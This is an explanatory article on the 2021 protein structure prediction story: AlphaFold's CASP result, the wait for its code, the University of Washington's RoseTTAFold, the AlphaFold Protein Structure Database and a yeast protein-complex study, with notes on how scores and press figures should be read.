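# Robert F. Service's 2021 reporting on RoseTTAFold, AlphaFold's code and the protein structure database

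## The 2020 AlphaFold result and the wait for its code

Protein structure prediction means computing a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, the small molecules that make up the protein. Biologists had worked on the problem for about fifty years by November 2020, when DeepMind, a London company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, showed that its AI system AlphaFold could predict the shapes of most single proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. Nobody outside the company could run the system or read a full account of it until 2021, when DeepMind published its method and the University of Washington released a rival program, RoseTTAFold.

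Robert F. Service covered these events for the magazine Science, which he joined in 1994. He writes about chemistry and materials science, and according to 1619 Education's *Robert F. Service*, his subjects range from solar energy to proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. He also covered the 2020 result, and Smithsonian Magazine drew on that story when it reported that scientists had worked out the shapes of about 170,000 proteins and had at least 200 million to go. The 170,000 figure is better read as the number of structures in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where laboratories deposit them. Some proteins appear there more than once, and the number of different proteins with a known structure was closer to 100,000.

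### From sequence to shape

Every amino acid adds the same few atoms to a protein's backbone, plus a side chain that varies by amino acid. The finished chain folds up, and the positions its atoms settle into are the protein's structure. Much of biology depends on that structure. Most drugs, for instance, work by fitting into a pocket on a protein's surface.

In his 1972 Nobel lecture, the chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that a protein's amino acid sequence alone should determine its structure. If so, a computer should be able to predict the structure from the sequence, but not by trying every possible shape. Cyrus Levinthal had estimated in 1969 that a typical protein could take up some 10^300 shapes, too many to try in the age of the universe. Proteins can fold in milliseconds because the chain's energy falls as it folds, which steers it towards its final shape.

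Laboratories determine a protein's structure by experiment. In X-ray crystallography, researchers crystallise a purified protein, fire X-rays at the crystals and work out the positions of the atoms from the pattern of scattered rays. In cryo-electron microscopy, they flash-freeze the protein and image it with electrons. Both methods take much trial and error on equipment that costs millions of dollars, and some proteins, especially those in cell membranes, hardly crystallise at all. Even a good crystal may not be enough, because the detectors record the strength of the scattered rays but not their phase (how the waves line up), which the calculation also needs. One structure can take months or years. Protein sequences, by contrast, can be read cheaply from genes, and DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), the company's announcement of its result, counted 180 million of them on file.

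Those sequences hold a good deal of information about shape. Related proteins in different species tend to keep the same fold while their sequences drift apart. A multiple sequence alignment puts each related sequence in its own row, so that each column holds the amino acids at one matching position. Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, a blog post by a doctoral student who attended the 2020 contest meeting, gives a simple example. A negatively charged amino acid lies far along the chain from a positively charged one but touches it in the folded protein, and their attraction helps to hold the fold together. If a mutation makes the first one positive, the two repel each other, and evolution will favour a second mutation that makes the other negative. Over many species, the two columns change together. Researchers can therefore infer that columns that change together probably mark amino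 acids that touch, and enough such pairs determine a fold.

For years this worked badly, because comparing columns two at a time could not distinguish pairs that touch from pairs linked only indirectly. Statistical methods that weighed all the pairs at once, and then neural networks, fixed much of that. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, put the accuracy of the most confident contact predictions at around 20% up to 2014, just under 50% in 2016 and around 70% in 2018.

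### The blind test

Those percentages come from CASP, a contest held every two years in which groups predict protein structures that laboratories have determined, or will soon determine, but have not published. John Moult of the University of Maryland and others started it in 1994, after a run of reported successes that did not carry over into practice. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, suggest that some of these were "postdiction", with the predictors already knowing the answer. To prevent this, the organisers send out only the sequences, and teams have three weeks to return their models (automatic servers get 72 hours). Independent assessors compare the models with the laboratory structures, seeing only group numbers instead of team names. In 2020, 97 groups from 19 countries sent in more than 67,000 predictions.

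The main score, the global distance test or GDT, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the model over the laboratory structure and check how far the central carbon atom of each amino acid lies from its proper place:

GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

Here P1 is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), P2 the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A model with 80% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 95% within 2 and all of them within 4 scores 93.75. A score near 20 is close to random, and one near 50 means the overall fold is right. The score at which a model is as good as an experiment is a matter of judgement. Moult informally says about 90, while Lupas and colleagues say 95.

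AlphaFold's median score was 92.4. On the hardest targets, proteins with no detectable relative of known structure, its median was 87.0, while the runners-up usually scored below 60. Another group did better than AlphaFold on only four targets in the contest.

Several figures for AlphaFold's error in ångströms are in circulation. The best known comes from *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), which DeepMind's team published the following July. It gives a median backbone error of 0.96 ångström, against 2.8 for the next best method, measured over the best-placed 95% of each protein's amino acids. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. DeepMind's announcement in November had given an average error of about 1.6, and the Oxford student calculated a mean of 3.8 from the models on the contest's website. The usual formula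 squares each error before averaging, so a single misplaced loop can greatly increase the figure for a protein that is otherwise nearly perfect. The comparison with the next best method is more informative than any of these figures alone, because it uses the same measure for both methods.

AlphaFold's scores were so high that the assessors wondered about cheating. At an online meeting in August 2020, when they knew AlphaFold only as group 427, the assessor Nick Grishin said the group was close to solving the problem "or they cheated somehow". Another assessor, Andrei Lupas, tested this with a membrane protein whose structure his laboratory had failed to solve for almost a decade. The laboratory had X-ray data but could not recover the phases, which a predicted model can supply only if it is already very close to the true structure. Since nobody knew the structure, it could not have been leaked.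 The laboratory solved it readily with group 427's models. The other teams' models had roughly the right fold, but their details were too inaccurate to be much use.

"In some sense the problem is solved," Moult said, as quoted in Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*. The qualifier matters because the result held for single chains with a stable fold, and AlphaFold needed the sequence and structure databases to achieve it. The result did not cover how proteins move or, for the most part, how they join into complexes (two or more chains bound together). CASP has moved on to harder questions. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* (Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues, 2025) deals with RNA, proteins bound to small molecules, and proteins with more than one shape.

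### Thirty minutes

John Jumper explained AlphaFold's method to the other contestants for the DeepMind team on 1 December 2020. The meeting's programme, CASP's *14th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein* (2020), lists his talk from 10:50 to 11:20, with 15 minutes for questions at the end of the session.

He did share the main ideas. The slides, *AlphaFold 2* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2020), list every database the system drew on, all of them public. The main change since 2018 was that a single network now took in the alignment and produced the structure directly, whereas the earlier AlphaFold had predicted distances between amino acids and then searched for a shape to fit them. The new network used attention, a technique from language processing in which a network learns which parts of its input matter to which others. It treated the protein's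 backbone as separate rigid pieces to be shifted and turned into place. Jumper also disclosed that his team had helped the system by hand, folding one very large protein in four parts and adding five sequences to the alignment for a coronavirus protein called ORF8.

He did not give enough detail for others to rebuild the system. He did not fully describe the network's layers or how DeepMind had trained them, and he shared neither the code nor the weights, which are the numbers a network learns in training and without which the code cannot make useful predictions. The Oxford student concluded that nobody could attempt a similar model from this information. Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who organise the contest, write that CASP expects speakers to describe their methods about as fully as a published paper would, and that DeepMind fell short of this. CASP encourages groups to release their code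 but cannot make them.

Almost six months later, in May 2021, Lupas and colleagues published a review that could still describe the method only "to the extent revealed", even though they had judged AlphaFold's entry and used its models to solve a structure of their own. They pieced their description together from Jumper's talk and outside experts' interpretations of it.

### The complaint and DeepMind's answer

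By the Oxford student's count, just over a third of the questions in the meeting's chat box were about the code. Jumper replied that DeepMind was having "internal discussions" about making the work available and hoped to announce something in early January. The student worried that Alphabet would keep AlphaFold as a commercial product, which would stall the field for some time. That would also raise a question of fairness, because academic laboratories had produced most of the roughly 170,000 structures DeepMind used to train its system, and taxpayers had paid for much of that work.

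DeepMind's release of its 2018 method gave some grounds for worry. The paper came out more than a year after that year's contest, and its code lacked the part that prepares the network's input. The student and some colleagues in Oxford tried to recreate that part from the written description but got no meaningful results. DeepMind says it published the method "with associated code", while Kryshtafovych and colleagues say there was no code release. The missing part probably explains the disagreement.

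University groups had little prospect of starting again from scratch. DeepMind had trained the final model for a few weeks on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips, which the company equated to 100 to 200 graphics processors. Two of the best academic teams, those of David Baker and Yang Zhang, said they had used about four. The student estimated that repeating the final training run would cost $25,000 to $200,000 in rented computing, and put the cost of all the experiments leading up to it at several million dollars. University groups were short of ideas as well as chips. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, a blog post written after the full method came out, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi recalls guessing soon after the contest that academics would have needed ten years to get as far, while a friend guessed two.

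The organisers, Kryshtafovych and colleagues, accept that the delay caused controversy but think it may not have been critical, given what happened after 2018. DeepMind was slow to give details then too, yet by 2020 other groups had overtaken the first AlphaFold, and free public servers performed about as well as it had. This is good evidence that a field can catch up without the winner's code. But catching up took two years, and a server that might match AlphaFold in 2022 would not have helped a biologist with a protein to study in early 2021, so it is weaker evidence that the wait did no harm.

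DeepMind said throughout that publication and access were on the way. Its November announcement said that it was preparing a paper for a peer-reviewed journal and "exploring how best to provide broader access". Meanwhile, it was looking into particular diseases with a few specialist groups, and it invited other researchers to write in, though it warned that it could not answer everyone. Jumper's last slide also promised a paper and "broad access". Neither document gave a date, committed the company to releasing the new code or mentioned a price. The wording was firmer by the time the paper had passed peer review. *DeepMind unveils how it solved a 50-year-old scientific challenge* (Kahn, 2021) quotes a statement by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, that the company had pledged "broad, free access" for scientists.

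DeepMind may well have meant to open the code all along. A post on the forum of Foldit, an online protein-folding game, quotes one of the paper's reviewers as saying that the company had this plan well before RoseTTAFold appeared. The quotation is second-hand, but a reviewer was better placed than most to know. Other scientists had only the slides and the announcement to go on, and Baker's laboratory in Seattle had already started building its own version.

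## RoseTTAFold and the release of AlphaFold's code, June and July 2021

Minkyung Baek, a postdoctoral researcher in Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, led the work on that version. In Endpoints News' *'They have shown that this is not some impossible thing'*, Baek said of DeepMind's 2020 result, "It felt like I just lost my job." The laboratory had a head start on most others. Its own program, trRosetta, had been the next best method in the 2020 contest, and Jumper's talk had revealed AlphaFold's main ideas. "Our work is really based on their advances," Baker told Science, in a remark repeated in GeekWire's *New protein folding technology*.

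In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) list five ideas they took from the talk. AlphaFold read the multiple sequence alignment itself, whereas earlier programs used statistics computed from it. It used attention instead of convolution, an older technique that is good at finding patterns among neighbours but poor at relating amino acids far apart in the chain. It passed information back and forth between two sets of data, one about the sequence and one about the distances between pairs of amino acids. It adjusted the atoms' coordinates directly, using a network whose output turns and shifts along with its input, so the network didn't have to learn the same shape again in every orientation. Finally, DeepMind had trained the whole system end to end, using errors in the final coordinates to adjust every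 weight, including those used to process the sequence.

It was unclear how these parts fitted together, so Baek's group tried many arrangements. An early version with two sets of data, for sequence and distances, did considerably better than trRosetta. The group then added a third set.

They posted the result in mid-June 2021 in a preprint (a paper made public before peer review) titled *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track network*. By 16 June the news had reached the message board of Rosetta@home, a project in which volunteers lend computing time to Baker's laboratory. A member posting as Jim1348 (2021) shared the abstract there, and later shared a tweet in which AlQuraishi called the gains over trRosetta "pretty impressive" but "not quite yet at AlphaFold2 level". The laboratory also opened a web server where anyone could submit a sequence.

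### Three tracks

RoseTTAFold works on three descriptions of a protein at once, each in its own track. The one-dimensional track contains the alignment. The two-dimensional track is a square table with a row and a column for every amino acid, and each cell describes the distance between two amino acids and their relative orientation. The three-dimensional track contains coordinates for the backbone.

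Suppose that columns 12 and 80 of the alignment change together. The table's cell for 12 and 80 then shifts towards a short distance, and the third track moves the two amino acids closer in space. If this also brings 80 up against 45, the new position feeds back into the table, and the network can recheck the alignment for signs that 45 and 80 touch. This example is simplified. Nobody programs these steps, and the network learns from known structures which adjustments tend to work.

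Three tracks take up a lot of memory, and the group's hardware could not handle large proteins during training. Baek and colleagues therefore trained the network on pieces, each made of two separate stretches of a chain totaling 260 amino acids. To predict a whole protein, RoseTTAFold runs on many such pieces and averages the results. This was more accurate than predicting the whole protein at once, possibly because each piece can draw on the related sequences most relevant to it. As a side effect of training on two stretches with a gap between them, the network can also accept two different proteins.

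The program comes in two versions, which differ in the last step. One passes the predicted distances and orientations to PyRosetta, a modelling package, which builds a full model with side chains. The other, the end-to-end version, produces the coordinates itself, but only for the backbone. The PyRosetta version was more accurate.

### How well it worked

RoseTTAFold beat the two best automatic servers on the proteins from the 2020 contest, as well as the Baker laboratory's own entry, which had come second overall, but it did not match AlphaFold. The group ran this comparison after the contest, so it was not a blind test. However, the two-track and three-track networks learned from identical training data, which made comparing them a fair check of the design, and the three-track network did better.

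The group tested RoseTTAFold blind on CAMEO, a continuous version of the contest that sends servers the sequences of structures as laboratories deposit them in the Protein Data Bank. Between 15 May and 19 June 2021, RoseTTAFold came first on 69 targets rated medium or hard. The four rivals that Baek and colleagues name were not a strong field. They included Robetta, the laboratory's own earlier server, and BestSingleTemplate, a baseline that relies on the closest known structure, but not AlphaFold.

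Baek and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the remaining gap: their hardware limited the size of the network, DeepMind may have had a better design or training objective, and DeepMind used far more computing for each prediction. They tried using more computing themselves by feeding predictions back in as starting templates and by using random samples of the alignment. Some of the resulting models were better, but the program's own accuracy estimates were not reliable enough to identify them.

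To test whether the models were good enough for laboratories to use, the group took four sets of X-ray data that researchers had been unable to solve using any known structure as a guide. The data came from a cattle enzyme, a bacterial enzyme, a protein from the surface layer of a bacterium and a protein secreted by a fungus. As with Lupas's membrane protein, a model had to supply the missing phases. RoseTTAFold's models worked in all four cases, and trRosetta's in none.

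For one part of the surface protein, 95 amino acids in the RoseTTAFold model aligned to within 3 ångströms of their true positions, with an average error of 0.98 ångström. For the closest structure in the archive, 54 did, with an average error of 1.69 ångströms. The archive had no related structure for the other part. Four cases is a small sample, and the group does not say how many it tried. But these four are strong evidence, because a poor model would not have been enough to solve the crystal structure.

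The predicted shape of a fifth protein, part of a human signalling enzyme's complex, was less accurate. It still fitted a blurry cryo-electron microscopy map well enough to guide the modelling, though even its best-ordered strands were off by 3 ångströms on average.

The group also predicted shapes for 693 domains (sections of a protein that fold as units) from human proteins that cause disease when mutated or that laboratories have studied intensively. More than a third of the predictions had a high confidence level, which had corresponded to an average error of 2.6 ångströms on the contest proteins. One of the proteins was TANGO2, whose loss causes a metabolic disorder and whose function was unknown. The model resembled a family of enzymes, and three of the known harmful mutations lay near what would be the active site. This gives biochemists a good lead, but a predicted shape cannot show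 that the protein is an enzyme.

### The events of 15 July

On 15 July 2021, Science published the RoseTTAFold paper and Nature published DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold. In *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all*, UW Medicine's press office announced that "the wait is now over" and that, "unlike DeepMind", the university's team had already made its method freely available. The comparison had been true for a month, but it went out of date on the day of the announcement because DeepMind released AlphaFold's code with its paper.

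By then, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *RoseTTAFold* (2021), people had submitted more than 4,500 proteins to the new server in a month, which shows how much demand had built up. The figure counts proteins, not users, so a few laboratories could account for many of them, and it does not measure how many predictions were useful. GeekWire reported that a biochemist at the Technical University of Denmark had tweeted that RoseTTAFold helped to solve the structure of an enzyme that had given the laboratory "a lot of headache".

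Kahn mistakenly wrote that day that outside scientists would still have to train the network themselves before they could get useful predictions. That would have made the release of little use to most biologists, given the resources the training run had required. In a post a week later, DeepMind (2021) said the release included a trained model and a script for running it on new sequences. Soon after the release, Blopig's *AlphaFold 2 is here*, a post on the Oxford group's blog, also reported that there was "no small print this time" and that the program ran on any protein, which Blopig had checked.

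Hassabis called the release a "first step" and promised more news soon. DeepMind had probably submitted its paper before the Seattle preprint came out, because a long technical paper rarely passes peer review and is published within four weeks of submission. The preprint therefore probably did not prompt the release, but competition may still have affected its timing or how much the company made public.

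### Inside AlphaFold

DeepMind's paper allowed a proper comparison of AlphaFold's design with RoseTTAFold's. The first of AlphaFold's two stages, which DeepMind calls the Evoformer, consists of 48 blocks that run one after another. Each block works on two tables, the alignment and a table of pairs like the one in RoseTTAFold's second track.

Within a block, evidence from the alignment updates the table of pairs, and the table of pairs in turn influences which parts of the alignment the network attends to. The block also checks the pairs against one another in threes. If d(i,j) is the distance between amino acids i and j, then for any third amino acid k

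d(i,k) ≤ d(i,j) + d(j,k)

since one side of a triangle cannot be longer than the other two together. If 12 is close to 80 and 80 is close to 45, then 12 cannot be far from 45. The network does not apply this formula as a fixed rule. Jumper and colleagues arranged the calculations so that each pair draws on the two other sides of every triangle it belongs to, which makes it easier for the network to learn distances that can all hold in one solid object.

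The second stage, the structure module, turns the result into a shape. The rigid pieces of backbone that Jumper had described, one for each amino acid, all start at the same point, facing the same way. The module can break the chain while moving them into place, which lets it correct one region without moving the rest of the protein. A final physics-based clean-up repairs the remaining faults in the geometry but does not measurably improve accuracy. Small networks also predict the angles of the side chains and a confidence score for each amino acid, the pLDDT, which runs from 0 to 100.

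In training, DeepMind scored each prediction by laying it over the true structure many times, aligning a different amino acid each time and measuring how far the atoms were from their correct positions. This detects mirror images, because a left-handed copy of a right-handed protein has all the correct distances between its atoms but does not fit over the original. The team also had a trained network predict structures for about 350,000 sequences with no known structure, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and real structures. This considerably improved accuracy.

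Baek and colleagues, working from the talk, described AlphaFold as processing three-dimensional coordinates only after it had finished processing the sequence and residue pairs, whereas RoseTTAFold processes all three together. This is correct for a single pass through AlphaFold's network. But AlphaFold also feeds its output back in and runs again, so an early predicted structure can still influence how the network processes the alignment. Jumper and colleagues found that this step, called recycling, contributes markedly to accuracy.

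The Evoformer also seems to represent a protein's structure well before the second stage begins. DeepMind trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 blocks and examined the structure each one produced over four passes, 192 in all. For a bacterial transport protein called LmrP, the right structure appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, the coronavirus protein for which the team had intervened manually in 2020, the network rearranged the pieces almost to the end. The designs of AlphaFold and RoseTTAFold are therefore less different than the number of tracks suggests, and the third track can hardly be essential to high accuracy, since AlphaFold was more accurate without one.

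### Ten minutes on a gaming computer

Service covered the two programs for Science in mid-July. According to GeekWire's summary of the magazine's account, AlphaFold was more accurate, but RoseTTAFold performed nearly as well and was better at predicting some aspects of protein structure. The papers support the comparison of overall accuracy, though "nearly" is generous. The claim that RoseTTAFold was better in some respects is harder to trace to the papers, because Baek and colleagues rank AlphaFold higher on the contest proteins and don't claim that RoseTTAFold did better on any aspect of single-protein structure.

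The Institute for Protein Design also promoted RoseTTAFold's speed, advertising a structure in "as little as ten minutes on a single gaming computer". That figure applies to proteins of fewer than 400 amino acids and to the less accurate, end-to-end version, which leaves out the side chains. It excludes the search for related sequences and templates, which takes about an hour and a half. With the more accurate version, a user would wait more than two and a half hours in total.

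Baek and colleagues contrasted their single quick pass with DeepMind's reported use of several graphics processors for days on one prediction. DeepMind had worked that way in the contest, but the code it released in July was much faster, partly because the team had found almost no loss of accuracy without ensembling, which means running part of the network several times on different samples of the alignment.

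| Program | Graphics card | Amino acids | Time on the card | Not included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold, end-to-end | RTX 2080 | under 400 | about 10 minutes | search, about 1.5 hours |
| RoseTTAFold with PyRosetta | RTX 2080 | under 400 | 5 minutes | search, plus an hour on 15 processor cores |
| AlphaFold with ensembling | V100 | 384 | 9.2 minutes | search and clean-up |
| AlphaFold without ensembling | V100 | 384 | 1.1 minutes | search and clean-up |

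These times do not show which program is faster. The RTX 2080 is a card for gaming computers, and the V100 is a more powerful card for data centres. AlphaFold's times are also for one model, while DeepMind normally runs five and keeps the prediction with the highest confidence, which would take about 5.5 minutes instead of 1.1. Still, the times give no reason to think AlphaFold was slow by the time anyone outside DeepMind could use it. RoseTTAFold's clearer advantage was that it could run on cheap equipment. For proteins of more than 400 amino acids, the PyRosetta version needed only 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, while the end-to-end version needed 24.

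For many users the search would have taken longer than the prediction, but they could not safely skip it, because AlphaFold's accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences. Jumper and colleagues reran AlphaFold on the contest proteins without two of their largest sequence collections, which include many sequences from soil and seawater microbes. Removing either one lowered the average GDT score by less than a point, but removing both lowered it by 6.1 points. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, while a few fell by more than 20 points.

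### Single proteins and complexes

GeekWire's summary of Science's account also noted that DeepMind had run AlphaFold on single proteins, while RoseTTAFold could predict how proteins fit together in complexes. Researchers usually modeled a complex by predicting each protein separately and then trying to dock the two rigid shapes, which works badly if the proteins change shape when they bind. RoseTTAFold takes the sequences together and folds the chains jointly, in about 30 minutes on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

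Baek and colleagues tested RoseTTAFold on bacterial complexes of two and three chains whose structures were already known. In "many cases" its models came very close to those structures, scoring above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The network had trained only on single chains, so it could not have memorised how these chains fit together. It did better when more related sequences were available, which suggests that it was using pairs of positions that change together across two proteins, as it does within one.

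They then modelled a human complex of four chains, in which interleukin-12, a signalling protein of the immune system, is bound to its receptor. An existing microscope map showed the overall arrangement but was too blurred to show how one part of interleukin-12 touches the receptor. This detail matters to drug designers, who want to block interleukin-12 without also blocking its close relative interleukin-23. The RoseTTAFold model fitted the map well and predicted a specific contact between two amino acids, similar to one in the interleukin-23 complex. That similarity makes the predicted contact plausible, but the fit to the map is weak evidence for it because the map lacked detail there.

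AlphaFold could also predict the shapes of some proteins that form complexes. Jumper and colleagues report that it was often accurate for proteins that bind to copies of themselves, even when the chains wind tightly around one another. In one example it correctly predicted the structure of a protein that forms an intertwined group of three, although it had not been told how many copies there were and a single chain would not hold that shape alone. This is probably because the program was trained to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, where many proteins are recorded as part of a complex.

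However, predicting a chain's shape inside a complex is easier than working out how different proteins fit together, and Science's account of the harder task was fair. AlphaFold was much weaker on chains shaped mainly by contact with other kinds of protein. DeepMind acknowledged this in its paper and expected a future system to fix it. That system, AlphaFold-Multimer, followed in a preprint in October 2021, according to *Publications, GitHub code and database*, a training page from the Belgian research institute VIB. In the meantime, some of the people who wanted to model complexes could use RoseTTAFold.

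## The structure database and the Breakthrough of the Year, July to December 2021

On 22 July 2021, a week after the release of AlphaFold's code, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) put about 350,000 of the program's predictions online in the AlphaFold Protein Structure Database. Biologists could now look up a protein's predicted shape without running AlphaFold themselves. The first release covered humans and 20 other commonly studied organisms, including the mouse, the fruit fly, the bacterium *E. coli* and the malaria parasite.

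In EMBL-EBI's *DeepMind and EMBL release the most complete database of predicted 3D structures* (2021), the partners promised more than 100 million structures within months, covering "almost every sequenced protein known to science". According to AIhub's *DeepMind and EMBL release database of predicted protein structures* (2021), the 100 million referred to UniRef90, a version of the UniProt sequence catalogue that keeps one sequence from each group of very similar ones.

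Ewan Birney, EMBL-EBI's director, predicted that the collection would be one of the most important datasets since the mapping of the human genome. Edith Heard, who headed its parent organisation, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), said AlphaFold had learned from public data, "so it makes sense for its predictions to be public". That partly answered the complaint about fairness from the previous December. Birney and Heard both had a stake in the project, and Birney was also an author of the accompanying paper. Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who was not an author, said the advance had come "long before many people in the field would have predicted", as quoted in Medical Xpress' *AI's human protein database a 'great leap' for research* (2021).

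*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) describes the human part of the database. Laboratories had already deposited more than 50,000 human protein structures, but these covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, because many were of the same proteins or of fragments. The team ran AlphaFold on one sequence for each human gene and obtained predictions for 20,296 of 20,614. Most of the missing proteins were longer than 2,700 amino acids, a limit the team set to keep running times manageable. The predictions therefore cover 98.5% of the proteins but only 92.5% of the amino acids.

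The run took the equivalent of 930 days on a single V100 graphics card, or under ten days on a hundred. Making one model of each protein instead of the usual five would have taken about 190 days on a single card.

### What the confidence score measures

Every amino acid in the database has a pLDDT, AlphaFold's estimate of how well the prediction would match a laboratory structure. The score it estimates, the local distance difference test or lDDT, compares distances within the model to distances within the real protein. For each amino acid, it takes the distances from the central carbon atom to those of all neighbours within 15 ångströms in the laboratory structure:

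lDDT = (F0.5 + F1 + F2 + F4) / 4

F0.5 is the percentage of these distances that the model reproduces to within 0.5 ångström, F1 the percentage within 1 ångström, and so on. Suppose an amino acid has 20 neighbours, and the model reproduces 12 of the distances to within 0.5 ångström, 16 to within 1, 19 to within 2 and all 20 to within 4. The percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, so the score is 83.75.

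AlphaFold has no laboratory structure to compare with when it predicts a new protein, so the estimate is only useful if it is usually right. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues checked it on 10,215 protein chains that were too recent to be in the training data. The best-fitting line was

lDDT = 0.967 × pLDDT + 1.9

which means that amino acids with a pLDDT of 90 had a true score of about 89 on average. Individual amino acids varied much more (the correlation was 0.73), so the score is more reliable for a whole region than for a single position.

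The team treats a pLDDT above 70 as a sign that the backbone is generally correct. Above 90, the side chains are usually right too, and in tests the first angle of the side chain was correct about 80% of the time. But the score is local, so it gives little information about how distant parts of a protein fit together. A protein made of two well-predicted domains can have high scores throughout even if the domains are wrongly positioned relative to each other. On 151 long chains with little resemblance to known structures, 70% of the predictions scored above 0.7 on a measure of overall shape that runs from 0 to 1.

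### What "44% of human proteins" means

Several percentages for the human predictions went into circulation, and they don't all count the same thing.

| Measure | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory structure available before the release | amino acids | 17% |
| Any prediction of the full chain | proteins | 98.5% |
| pLDDT above 70 on at least three quarters of the sequence | proteins | 43.8% |
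| pLDDT above 70 | amino acids | 58.0% |
| pLDDT above 90 | amino acids | 35.7% |

The 43.8%, or nearly 44%, is the share of proteins in which at least three-quarters of the amino acids have a pLDDT above 70. It is easy to misread as the share of proteins whose structures AlphaFold got right. A protein of 400 amino acids counts if at least 300 of them score above 70. If only 290 do, the protein doesn't count, even if those 290 form a complete and accurately predicted enzyme and the other 110 are a floppy tail. All 290 still count towards the 58.0%. A protein that does count may have up to a quarter of its sequence predicted badly. The three-quarters threshold is reasonable, but a different one would give a different percentage.

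The World Economic Forum's headline, *DeepMind has put almost every protein in the human body online* (2021), is consistent with the 98.5% figure, which is the share of human proteins that have a prediction, whatever its confidence. Kahn (2025), in *Five years on, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold*, wrote that about 36% of the predictions for human proteins are high-confidence, but that figure is the share of amino acids predicted with high confidence. For researchers interested in one protein, the confidence scores along its sequence are more useful than these totals.

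### "Solved" and "disordered"

In structural biology, solving a structure means working it out from experimental data. Baek and colleagues used the word in this sense when they wrote that RoseTTAFold "enables solutions" of difficult X-ray and microscope problems. Tabak, the acting director of the US National Institutes of Health, used it more loosely in his post *Biomedical Research Leads Science's 2021 Breakthroughs*. He wrote that Baker's laboratory had used the program to "solve hundreds of new protein structures", but the laboratory had only predicted most of them.

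The distinction matters even when a prediction is very good. AlphaFold's model of glucose-6-phosphatase, an enzyme that carries out the last step in making glucose, had a median pLDDT of 95.5. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues knew of no laboratory structure of the enzyme. They noticed an amino acid at the model's active site that nobody seemed to have discussed, and suggested that it might act as a gate. The high score is good evidence for where the amino acid sits, but a single static structure can't show that a gate opens and closes. The team presented the idea as a hypothesis for experiments to confirm.

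Many proteins contain disordered stretches, which have no fixed shape. An earlier study estimated that these make up 37% to 50% of the amino acids in human proteins. About 34.5% of human amino acids had a prediction with a pLDDT of 70 or below, and another 7.5% had no prediction. Together these make about 42%, which is within the earlier estimate, but this doesn't show that the amino acids with low-scoring or missing predictions are the disordered ones.

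Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues tested the link on a benchmark of proteins with known disordered regions. When they compared a disordered amino acid with an ordered one, the disordered one had the lower pLDDT about 90% of the time, a result comparable to that of the best specialised program. A low score is therefore good evidence that a region has no fixed shape on its own. However, some low-scoring regions take on a shape only when they bind to another protein, and others have a fixed shape that AlphaFold fails to find.

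Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database* describes a likely example, a slime mould protein that looked disordered when AlphaFold modelled a single chain. When AlphaFold modelled two copies together, they wound around each other, and each supplied half of a stable domain. The paired structure is also a prediction, so it suggests that the label "disordered" might be wrong but doesn't prove it.

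### The November study of protein complexes

Laboratories had structures for only a small share of the protein pairs that interact in a cell. Humphreys, Pei and colleagues, including Baker and Baek, used RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold together to look for interacting pairs in baker's yeast. Science published their study, *Computed structures of core eukaryotic protein complexes*, on 11 November 2021.

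The team joined each species' versions of the two proteins in a single row of an alignment. They then looked for columns that change together across the two proteins, a sign that the proteins may bind. Yeast suited this approach because it has only about 6,000 genes and many sequenced relatives, and because biologists could check the results against the many interactions they already knew.

The team could match 4,090 yeast proteins reliably to their counterparts in other species, which gave

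4,090 × 4,089 / 2 = 8,362,005 pairs

The team kept the roughly 4.3 million pairs that had more than 200 sequences in the alignment and fewer than 1,300 amino acids in total. AlphaFold would have needed between 100,000 and a million hours of graphics-card time for all of them. A smaller, two-track version of RoseTTAFold was about 100 times faster, taking 11 seconds for an alignment of 1,000 amino acids. The team used it to screen every pair, then ran AlphaFold on the best 5,495 after adapting its script to accept two chains. This produced 715 likely interactions, and the team expected 95% of them to be real.

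They also ran AlphaFold on pairs reported in earlier experiments, and it supported 1,251 of them. Since 461 pairs were on both lists, the total was 715 + 1,251 − 461 = 1,505. Laboratories had already determined structures for 699. Another 700 had some experimental support but no detailed structure, and 106 were new as far as the team knew. The study's summary lists 106 new assemblies and 806 without a known structure, but the 806 includes the 106. *Structures of core eukaryotic protein complexes*, a September preprint by Humphreys, Pei and colleagues (2021), had given lower figures of 104 and 608.

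In 92% of the 699 known structures used to check accuracy, at least half of the contacts that AlphaFold predicted confidently were also in the laboratory structure. But the models missed many other contacts, and AlphaFold confidently predicted only 47% of a standard set of well-established yeast interactions.

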